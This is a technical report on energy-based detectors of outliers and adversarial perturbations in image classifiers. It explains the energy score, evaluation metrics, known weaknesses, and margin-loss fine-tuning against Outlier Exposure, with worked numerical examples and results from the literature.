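# Energy-based detectors of outliers and adversarial perturbations: training, use and reliability

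## What an energy-based detector does and what it must catch

An energy-based detector checks whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. It computes a single number for each input, called the energy, and compares it with a threshold. Low energy means that the input looks like clean data, meaning unaltered inputs from the training distribution. When the energy is out of range, the system can refuse to answer, raise an alarm or pass the case to a person.

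Classifiers need such a check because they assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes will put even a medical scan or a page of text into one of the ten, and can do so with very high confidence. An attacker can also alter an input to change the classifier's answer or evade the detector. Most research on the subject uses small image collections, and three recur: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

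### Energy and probability

An energy function E takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one real number. The number can be negative and has no unit. The Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution, turns energies into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The exponential makes every value positive and gives the most weight to the lowest energies. The partition function, Z, adds up these weights over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to one. Because the total is fixed, lowering the energy in one region reduces the probability everywhere else, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives from the same formula.

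Nobody can compute Z exactly for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Each can take 256 levels, so there are about 10^7398 possible images, far too many to sum over. When E is a neural network, the integral has no closed form either. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes exact evaluation as generally impossible for images, audio and other high-dimensional data. Estimating Z from images sampled at random does not help much, because almost all of them are noise and miss the small low-energy regions that contribute most to the sum.

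A detector can manage without Z because it only has to rank inputs. The logarithm of the density is −E(x) − log Z, and log Z is the same for every input. For two inputs a and b it cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = E(b) − E(a)

If a has energy 2 and b has energy 5, the model's density at a is e³, or about 20, times its density at b, whatever the value of Z.

Adding 100 to every energy changes Z but not the density, so an energy of −7 can't be interpreted on its own. The builder has to measure the energies that the particular model assigns to clean inputs and set the threshold from those. The formula also describes only the model's density, and a model can assign high density to inputs unlike its training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which densities from deep generative models proved unreliable for spotting outliers.

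### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where a system in contact with a heat bath is exponentially less likely to be in a state of higher energy. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, applied this to a network of simple units, each either on or off. A positive weight on the link between two units means that they support each other, and a negative weight means that they conflict. The energy of the whole network is

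E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j + Σ θ_i s_i

where the first sum runs over pairs of units, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and θ_i is that unit's threshold. States that violate many constraints have high energy. Once the network reaches equilibrium at a temperature of 1, the difference in log probability between two states equals their difference in energy, with the sign reversed. This is the cancellation of Z again.

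In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) treat energy as a measure of how badly an input and a candidate answer fit together, without requiring normalized probabilities. Training lowers the energy of correct answers and raises the energy of incorrect ones. One use they list is detection, with the example of a face detector that compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold. Designers seldom know the threshold when they build the system, so they have to train it to give energies that rise as the image looks less like a face. LeCun and colleagues also warn that energies have arbitrary units, so the energies of two separately trained models may not be comparable. Converting them to probabilities would fix this but reintroduce Z, and they advise against it unless the application requires probabilities.

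### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Many detectors start from an ordinary classifier. For each class the classifier produces a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1 to f_K into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i)

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The highest, 0.94, is the softmax confidence, the usual baseline for detection. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is.

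Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". An image from outside those classes can still get a high softmax confidence if one logit is well above the others. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed computing an energy from the same logits, defined as the negative logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

### Low energy is normal, but check the sign

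In this report, clean inputs should have low energy and abnormal ones high energy. Papers often plot the negative of the energy. Liu and colleagues do so because detection research usually gives higher scores to the "positive" class, which for them is the clean data. In one of their examples, a clean CIFAR-10 image has an energy of −11.19 and an abnormal SVHN image has −7.11. Their plots show these values as 11.19 and 7.11, so the clean image has the higher score.

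The two conventions are easy to mix up. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the energy formula with its minus sign but says that outliers usually get "a lower free energy score" than clean inputs. That is true of the negative energy, but with the formula as printed, outliers usually get the higher value, as in the example above. A detector built from the sentence instead of the formula would reject clean images and accept outliers. Elsewhere in the chapter, he mentions that methods differ in the direction of their scores. Scoring a few dozen clean images and some obvious outliers is enough to show whether a given piece of code gives outliers higher or lower scores.

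### Three kinds of abnormal input

A natural outlier is an input that comes from a different distribution than the training data and that nobody has tampered with. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might be shown a house number, which fits none of its ten classes. Researchers distinguish near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, which differ mainly in what they depict, from far outliers, such as house numbers, which also differ in general appearance. Far outliers are usually easier to detect.

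An adversarial example is a clean input to which an attacker has added a small perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so it has a correct label, and the detector's task is to notice the tampering. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work that joins the two problems, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) place adversarial examples closer to the clean data than any other shift they consider, because the change is nearly invisible.

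The attacker can also start with an outlier and perturb it until it looks clean to the detector. This attack targets the detection score, so the classifier's output doesn't matter. The same technique can make a clean input look abnormal, and enough of these false alarms can make a detector useless.

All these attacks limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could replace the outlier with a clean photograph. The perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, where p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, the most common choice in this literature, size is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 then lets each value change by at most 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With p = 2, size is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

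Two common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixel values once, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and brings the image back within the limit on the perturbation's size whenever a step exceeds it. To attack an energy-based detector, the attacker replaces the loss with the energy and steps towards lower values.

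### Two measures: AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector assigns energies of −12, −11, −10, −9 and −6 to five clean inputs, and −8, −7, −5, −4 and −3 to five outliers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier gets a more abnormal score than a random clean input. The outlier has the higher energy in 23 of the 25 pairs of one outlier and one clean input, so the AUROC is 92%. The two exceptions pair the clean input at −6 with the outliers at −8 and −7. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. A value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score outliers as more normal than clean inputs.

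FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts at one particular threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of clean inputs. With only five clean inputs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is −6. It then also accepts the outliers at −8 and −7, which makes the FPR95 40%. If the one clean input at −6 had an energy of −9.5 instead, the AUROC would be 100% and the FPR95 zero. A detector can thus have a respectable AUROC and still accept many outliers at the threshold someone would actually use.

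The name FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) makes sense only if clean inputs are the positive class, as they are for Liu and colleagues. Valdenegro-Toro labels outliers as class 1. With that labelling, the same calculation would set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and give the share of clean inputs flagged, which is 20% in the example. The AUROC is the same either way. Both measures also apply to attacks, with attacked images in place of outliers.

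### Success on one kind does not carry over

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested several detection scores on the same 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, against natural outliers and against adversarial examples made with PGD. The attack targeted only the classifier, not any detector. The table gives the AUROC for the energy score, softmax confidence and a consistency score, which measures how well a prediction holds up under mild changes such as blur, noise and a slight rotation.

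| Abnormal input | Energy score | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.9% | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 36.6% | 37.0% | 82.9% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 10.6% | 10.5% | 80.0% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 72.6% |

The energy score detects natural outliers well but does worse than guessing on every attack. At the largest perturbation limit, an attacked image had a higher energy than a clean one in only about one pair in 45. A detector that could not tell attacked images from clean ones would score around 50%, so PGD must often lower the energy while it raises the classifier's loss. Softmax confidence fails in the same way, which suggests that the problem is in the logits both scores depend on. The consistency score ranks last on both sets of natural outliers but first by a wide margin on the attacks, so choosing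 a detector by its results on SVHN would have meant choosing the wrong one for PGD.

Another, more general reason to expect a gap is that natural outliers can lie far from the training data, while an adversarial example has to stay within a set distance of a clean image. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on a different detection method, cites this closeness in pixel space as a reason detectors based on confidence or likelihood struggle with adversarial examples. Even a very good model of the density of natural images might assign a nearly normal density to a cat image whose pixels have each changed by a few levels.

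Perturbed outliers are a separate problem because the attacker targets the detection score directly. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran 40 steps of PGD against the energy score of CIFAR-10 classifiers and averaged the results over six sets of outliers. When they perturbed the outliers to look clean, the AUROC was 55.2% at a limit of 2/255, 22.9% at 4/255 and 3.2% at 8/255. Even at the smallest limit, a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images also accepted 93.8% of the perturbed outliers (the FPR95). Perturbing the clean images to look abnormal lowered the AUROC less, to 72.3%, 51.2% and 20.8% at the same limits.

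Kalita and Singh tested different classifiers, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared exactly. The attacks also follow different gradients, one of the classifier's loss and the other of the energy. A detector that withstands perturbed outliers may therefore still miss adversarial examples aimed at the classifier, and the reverse is just as possible.

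## Reading an energy from a trained classifier

The classifiers in the tests above had learned only to sort images into classes. Their energy score is calculated post hoc from the logits they already produce, so anyone who can see those logits can compute it. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues derived the formula in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) by treating the classifier as a joint model of inputs and labels.

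### From logits to an energy

Grathwohl and colleagues give every pair of an input x and a label y an energy equal to minus the logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). The Gibbs distribution then turns the logits into a joint density:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z adds up the weights of all labels as well as all inputs. Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone:

p(x) = Σ exp(f_y(x)) / Z

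Since p(x) also equals exp(−E(x)) / Z, the energy of the input must be

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x))

Many papers call this the free energy, after a quantity of the same form in physics. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions don't change. The derivation adds a density over inputs, p(x), which ordinary classifier training does not fit to the data. Grathwohl and colleagues trained that density on images, while Liu and colleagues skipped this step and computed E(x) from ordinary classifiers.

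### What softmax confidence leaves out

With f_max as the largest logit, taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives an identity that Liu and colleagues use to compare the two scores:

log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + f_max(x)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives one input the logits 11, 2 and 1, and another the logits 7, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both inputs get a softmax confidence of 0.9998, but their energies are about −11.0 and −7.0. Adding each input's largest logit to its energy removes this difference of 4, because both results are almost zero.

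The same happens with the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images from Liu and colleagues, which have energies of −11.19 and −7.11 but softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. The identity implies that their largest logits were about 11.2 and 7.1. Clean inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, and these differences offset each other in the sum. Liu and colleagues therefore call softmax confidence a biased score.

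The identity also limits how far the negative energy can be from the largest logit, f_max. With K classes, softmax confidence is at least 1/K, so the energy can be at most log K below −f_max. Log K is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

If two predictions have the same largest logit, the less certain one has a slightly lower energy. Logits of 7, 7 and 7 give an energy of −8.1, while 7, −2 and −3 give −7.0. Softmax confidence ranks these two inputs in the opposite order. The best way to treat the smaller logits seems to depend on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), softmax confidence worked best on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone on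 a Swin Transformer.

### Cross-entropy leaves the energy open

Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The example above casts doubt on this. The second set of logits is the first with 4 subtracted from each, and the cross-entropy loss is the same for both, whichever class is correct. Training to minimise this loss therefore does not favour an energy of −11 over −7.

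The same holds for any amount c(x), even one that varies from input to input. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, write out the cancellation:

exp(f_y + c(x)) / Σ exp(f_i + c(x)) = exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i)

Adding c(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c(x)), which cancels, so the class probabilities stay the same. The energy, however, changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that the logits can be shifted this way and used this to define their density p(x). Sustek and colleagues add that standard training does not optimise p(x) at all.

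The extreme choice c(x) = 2E(x) reverses the energy ranking of all inputs without changing the loss. Adding 2E(x) to every logit of a trained classifier leaves its predictions, confidence and loss the same on every image, but changes its energy to E(x) − 2E(x) = −E(x). A detector with an AUROC of 92% would then have an AUROC of 8%. No proof that starts from the cross-entropy loss alone can rule out this modified classifier.

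### What the gradient argument shows

Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that ordinary training pushes down the energy of clean data. For one training image with correct label y, the loss can be written as

loss = E(x, y) − E(x)

They take the gradient and find that a training step lowers the energy of the correct pair, E(x, y), with a strength of 1 − p(y | x), and raises the energy of every other pair, E(x, j), with a strength of p(j | x). So far the argument is correct. They then observe that E(x) is close to E(x, y) when the correct label dominates the sum, and infer that E(x) falls as well.

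That last step needs the correct label to dominate already. Suppose, for simplicity, that a small step of size η acts directly on the logits. The energy of the input then changes by approximately

−η [p_y (1 − p_y) − Σ p_j²]

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the bracket is 0.21 − 0.05, and the energy falls by 0.16η. If the third class is correct, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.53, and the energy rises by 0.44η. When all classes are equally likely, as they roughly are at the start of training, the two terms cancel.

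In this calculation, the energy always falls once the correct class has a probability above one half. An accurate classifier meets this condition on most of its training images, so the claim is reasonable for them. The result may not hold exactly in a real network, because each training step changes weights that all inputs share. More importantly, the calculation covers only training images. If training lowered the energy of outliers by the same amount, it would not help the detector tell them apart.

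### Where the separation comes from

The energy can be split into a part that the loss acts on and a part that it leaves free. Let m(x) be the average of the K logits. Since log p_k(x) = f_k(x) + E(x) for every class k, averaging over the classes gives

E(x) = average of log p_k(x) − m(x)

For the logits 11, 2 and 1, the average log probability is −6.33 and m is 4.67, so the energy is −6.33 − 4.67 = −11.0. For 7, −2 and −3, the average log probability is also −6.33, but m is 0.67, so the energy is −7.0. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities, which determine the average log probability. Adding c(x) to every logit changes only m.

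The usual way of training classifiers restricts that second term. In the last layer, each class has a weight vector w_k, and its logit is the product of w_k and the features h(x), plus a constant. The features are the list of numbers that the rest of the network computes from the image. The gradient of the loss is (p_k − 1)h for the correct class's weight vector and p_k h for each of the others. Because the probabilities p_k add up to one, these gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged. Weight decay, which is commonly used and shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then pulls the sum towards zero. The mean logit is this sum multiplied by the features and divided by K, plus a constant, so it becomes nearly the same for every input.

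Under these conditions, one classifier would not produce both sets of logits in the example, because their means differ by 4, and the reversed classifier would not arise either. This restriction comes from the optimiser. Methods such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which breaks the exact cancellation.

Measured logits fit this account. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that clean inputs and outliers often have similar mean logits, but that clean inputs have more peaked ones, typically with a single dominant class. The score it proposes, LogitGap, uses the margins between logits, which don't change when c(x) is added to every logit. If the means are similar, the energy score must also get most of its information from peakedness. Energy can still work better than softmax confidence, which saturates near 1. Confidences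 of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, although the total probability of the other classes is a hundred times smaller in the second case.

Peakedness depends strongly on the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. If we ignore the constants, doubling the features doubles every gap between logits. Trained networks often produce longer feature vectors for clean inputs than for outliers. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) repeats a common explanation, that cross-entropy forces the features of training images to grow. Park, Chai and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). When they trained with weight decay, feature norms shrank overall, but the norms of clean inputs and outliers stayed clearly separated.

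Their explanation is that the norm acts as the confidence of a second, hidden classifier. To get this classifier, they replace the effective weights between a hidden layer and the logits with their signs, +1 or −1. They prove that if training has aligned the pattern of active and inactive units with the signs for the correct class, the sum of the absolute feature values equals the hidden classifier's largest logit. They checked this alignment on a small five-layer network.

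Park and colleagues also trained a larger network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of labels. The norm separated outliers from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when all images had the same label. It separated outliers from new clean images only when images sharing a label also had related content. This suggests that learning to tell images apart produces the gap, and that grouping related images makes it carry over to new data. The pattern is empirical, and some models don't follow it. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports feature norms that violate the assumption behind norm-based detectors like the one Park and colleagues propose, and suggests that such detectors may need special training.

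The energy also depends on factors unrelated to whether an input is an outlier. Some classes get larger logits than others on clean data even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by averaging the logits of clean calibration images class by class and subtracting these averages before computing the energy. The energy also varies with how difficult an image is to classify. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives the example of an easy image with an energy of −32.49 and a hard one with a much higher value.

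Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch cannot be repaired. In their view, scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, whereas a detector has to determine whether the input came from another distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs can label an aeroplane with high confidence if the plane has the features it uses to tell the two animals apart. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For softmax confidence, largest logit, energy and entropy, the average FPR95 was over 60%. When the clean images were photographs to which several labels applied, the AUROC against a set of outliers close to ImageNet was only about 60%, because the models' predictions for these normal images were uncertain.

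The formula for the energy supports much of this criticism. Because the mean logit is nearly constant, the score is a function of the class probabilities, which describe the known classes. The score can still be useful, since outliers often produce flatter logits. How often they do depends on the outliers, and training with the classifier's loss does not guarantee that they will.

### Results without retraining

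Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six sets of outliers, including textures, scenes and house numbers. Replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% without changing the network. The AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six sets. The benefit was therefore mostly at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the two scores had practically the same AUROC.

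The benefit was smaller on a harder task. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, the FPR95 fell from the baseline's 80.41% to 73.60%, and the AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. A detector that accepts almost three quarters of the outliers is of little use by itself.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a temperature T to the formula:

E(x; T) = −T log Σ exp(f_i(x) / T)

As T approaches zero, the energy becomes minus the largest logit. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, raising T from 1 to 1,000 made the FPR95 worse, so they recommend T = 1, which leaves nothing to tune. They attribute the worse result to more uniform predictions. A more specific reason may be that, for very large T, the energy approaches −T log K − m(x), where K is the number of classes and m(x) is the mean logit. The first term is the same for every input, so differences in energy come almost entirely from the mean logit, which cross-entropy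 does not constrain and which often differs little between clean inputs and outliers.

### Changes that the last layer cannot pass on

Even a large difference between an outlier and a clean input can be lost before the energy is computed. For example, if the last layer of a two-class classifier receives three features and uses the first as one logit and the second as the other, the features (7, −2, 0) and (7, −2, 50) have exactly the same energy, because the third feature has no effect on the logits.

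*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) shows that in most classifiers, the features can change without changing the energy. If W is the matrix of last-layer weights, changing the features by δ changes the logits by Wᵀδ. The energy stays the same whenever this product is zero, which means δ is in the null space of Wᵀ. With d features and K classes, the null space has at least d − K dimensions. The paper's CIFAR-10 network has 128 features and ten classes, so there are at least 118 dimensions in which the energy score can't detect a change. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, there are at least 28.

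Softmax confidence and the largest logit miss the same information as the energy, since they use the same logits. *GEODE* (2026) points out that the null space can carry the differences in feature norm that feature-based detectors rely on. *CORE* (2026) adds that logit-based scores also miss any outlier that produces confident logits, such as an image resembling one of the known classes. Some of Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the lost information matters. On CIFAR-100, a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of each class, had an FPR95 of 54.04%, almost 20 points lower than the energy score's. But it did slightly worse than energy on CIFAR-10, and it requires tuning.

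A second weakness is that some feature changes affect the logits only slightly. A change of length s orthogonal to the null space of W alters the logits by at least s times the smallest nonzero singular value of W. If that value is close to zero, an outlier can lie far from the clean data and still have almost the same energy.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose one remedy for each problem. They insert an extra linear layer that compresses the features before the last layer, and they add to the training loss a penalty that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. Both changes require training, so the score is no longer post-hoc. They tested the changes on methods that already train with artificial outliers, such as VOS, which samples the outliers in feature space, and Dream-OOD, which generates them as images. The table gives the average FPR95. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of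 ImageNet.

| Method and clean data | Features, before → after | Original | Extra layer | Extra layer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | 128 → 96 | 33.30% | 29.89% | 25.48% |
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | 128 → 10 | 33.30% | 37.18% | 35.99% |
| VOS, CIFAR-100 | 128 → 114 | 72.44% | 72.56% | 63.51% |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 512 → 100 | 50.96% | 42.77% | 66.15% |
| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100 | 512 → 100 | 39.98% | 35.60% | 35.93% |

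The main result is the 35.93% rate on ImageNet-100, which Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe as a 10.13% decrease. That figure is relative to the original rate; the absolute difference is about four percentage points. The extra layer alone did marginally better by this measure, but adding the penalty raised the AUROC from 92.64% to 93.12%. On CIFAR-100, the same combination reduced the Dream-OOD classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 31.76%.

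These figures are better evidence that the remedies work than that the null space is the main problem. Compressing the CIFAR-10 features to ten made detection worse than in the original network. If the null space were the main problem, this should have helped most, because a last layer with ten features and ten classes need not have one. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten features may be too few for VOS to create useful artificial outliers. They also trained with a single fixed random seed, and for the CIFAR datasets they report the penalty weights that worked best, so gains of a few points could be partly due to chance and selection.

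The extra layer shrinks the null space only for the compressed features. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so with ten classes their combined matrix still has at least 118 null dimensions among the original 128 features. Any improvement must come from how training reshapes the features, which may well happen when the artificial outliers are created in the compressed space.

A large smallest singular value also does not guarantee that the energy will change when the features change. Logits of 11, 2 and 1 have the same energy as logits of 2, 11 and 1, even though the features that produce them differ considerably. Compressing K logits into one number always gives many different inputs the same score.

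Some outliers are already hard to distinguish from the training data in the features, before the energy is computed. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so neither the energy nor a better last layer could recover the difference.

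## Fine-tuning with example outliers to create an energy gap

Ordinary training includes no outliers, so any energy gap between outliers and clean inputs is a by-product. A developer with example outliers can create the gap deliberately by fine-tuning, or training the finished classifier a little further with an extra term in the loss. Liu and colleagues proposed such a term together with the post-hoc energy score, and later work builds on it.

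### The margin loss

The full loss is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × L_energy

L_energy = mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first mean is over clean training inputs x_in, and the second is over example outliers x_out. The builder chooses the margins m_in and m_out as target energy levels, with m_in below m_out. A clean input adds to L_energy only when its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only when its energy is below m_out.

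Liu and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. With these margins, a clean input with an energy of −20 is 3 above its margin and has a loss of 3² = 9. An outlier at −11 is 6 below its margin and has a loss of 6² = 36. The factor of 0.1 reduces these losses to 0.9 and 3.6. Training then lowers the energy of the clean input and raises that of the outlier. The gradient is twice as large for the outlier because it is twice as far from its margin. Once an input passes its margin, this gradient is zero. Without this stopping point, the network could keep reducing the loss forever by moving the energies further apart.

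Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin m on the difference between the two energies, max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m). The difference could stabilize, but the energies themselves did not, and the researchers found training more stable with two separate margins.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the cross-entropy, so only the energy terms act on this shift. The gradient of the energy with respect to the last-layer weight vector of class k is −p_k h, where h is the feature vector. These gradients sum to −h over all classes, whereas those of cross-entropy sum to zero. Fine-tuning can therefore change the sum of the weight vectors, and with it the mean logit, which ordinary training keeps nearly constant. After fine-tuning, the energy can carry information about outliers that the class probabilities lack.

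### Running it, and a trap in the margins

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a trained WideResNet. They took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each training step used 128 labeled clean images and 256 outliers, which need no labels. Training ran for 10 epochs, or passes through the clean training set, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decreased gradually. This took about six minutes on one GPU. They chose the margins by comparing the FPR95 on validation data.

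The candidate values for the margins m_in and m_out must have been swapped in the main text of the paper. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out, but the appendix reports the best values as m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both.

With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, the clean input at −20 is already below its margin and the outlier at −11 is already above its margin, so both have zero cost. Any other input with an energy between −23 and −5 also has zero cost, and the network learns nothing about outliers. Cross-entropy still trains the classifier, so the program runs without an error, but an energy loss of almost zero from the first step is a warning sign.

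The correct margins depend on the network. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing candidates around the average energies that the trained classifier gives to clean inputs and to outliers, so the builder should measure these first. Their best margins, −23 for clean inputs and −5 for outliers, lie outside the range of energies in their one printed example, where the clean image was at −11.19 and the outlier at −7.11. These two images would add about 139 and 4.5 to the loss, so fine-tuning would at first mainly lower the clean image's energy. They found that the results depended little on m_out within the range they tried, but that too low an m_in can make optimisation difficult and detection worse.

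### Results against Outlier Exposure

Liu and colleagues mainly compared their method with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that also trains on example outliers. Outlier Exposure adds a cross-entropy term that pushes the class probabilities of each outlier towards the uniform distribution, which for ten classes means 10% each, and then uses softmax confidence to detect outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with both methods, using the same data, batch sizes and learning rate, and averaged the results over six sets of test outliers.

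| Clean data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 91.88% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Margin loss | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score, no fine-tuning | 73.60% | 79.56% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin loss | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

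Fine-tuning hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. (The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 error after fine-tuning as 4.98%, slightly higher than the figure in its table.) Each model was fine-tuned only once, with a fixed random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

More than half of the margin loss's improvement over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 comes from the SVHN house numbers, where the FPR95 was 65.91% with Outlier Exposure and 28.97% with the margin loss. On the other five sets, the margin loss gave an FPR95 only 4 to 7 points lower. The model fine-tuned with it still accepted 64.83% of the outliers in the resized indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN collection, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 21.23% without this fine-tuning.

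A network trained with the margin loss has to use the energy as its detection score, because the loss does not penalize confident predictions on outliers whose energy is above the margin. For example, if the margin is −5, an outlier with logits of 4, −3 and −3 incurs no penalty because its energy is about −4, but its softmax confidence is 0.998.

### What the ideal solution measures

According to the Gibbs formula, the energy should measure how dense the clean data are around an input. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning moves the energy toward a different quantity. They derived the energy at any input x for a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible expected loss.

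Let p be the probability that x is a clean input, given that it is either a clean input or a training outlier. Between the margins, the expected energy loss at x is

p (E − m_in)² + (1 − p) (m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

E = p m_in + (1 − p) m_out

The best energy for an input is an average of the two margins, weighted by the probability p that the input is clean. With margins of −23 and −5, −E = 18p + 5. An input that is certainly clean gets an energy of −23, one that is certainly an outlier gets −5, and one that is equally likely to be either gets −14. The cross-entropy term does not affect this result, because adding the same constant to every logit can produce any energy without changing the cross-entropy.

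The energy always falls as p rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as a binary classifier between clean data and training outliers would. This result doesn't depend on the Gibbs density. If clean data and outliers have equal weight, as they do in the margin loss, p is the clean density at x divided by the sum of the clean and outlier densities at x.

The fine-tuned energy can rank inputs very differently from the density of clean data. Suppose the clean density is 1 and the outlier density is 9 at one point, so p = 0.1 and the energy is −6.8. At another point, the clean density is 0.01 and the outlier density is 0.0001, so p = 0.99 and the energy is −22.8. Clean inputs are a hundred times rarer at the second point, yet the detector scores it as much more normal because training outliers are much rarer there than clean inputs. Where neither group has any examples, the loss does not constrain the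 energy, which then depends on how the network generalises.

Uniform noise would solve the problem in theory, but it worked poorly when tested. Its density is the same everywhere, so p would rise and fall only with the density of clean data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier that separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other sets of outliers was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The network learns almost nothing about real images because noise is so easy to recognise.

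Outlier Exposure has a different ideal solution. With K classes, its softmax confidence becomes

p (q − 1/K) + 1/K

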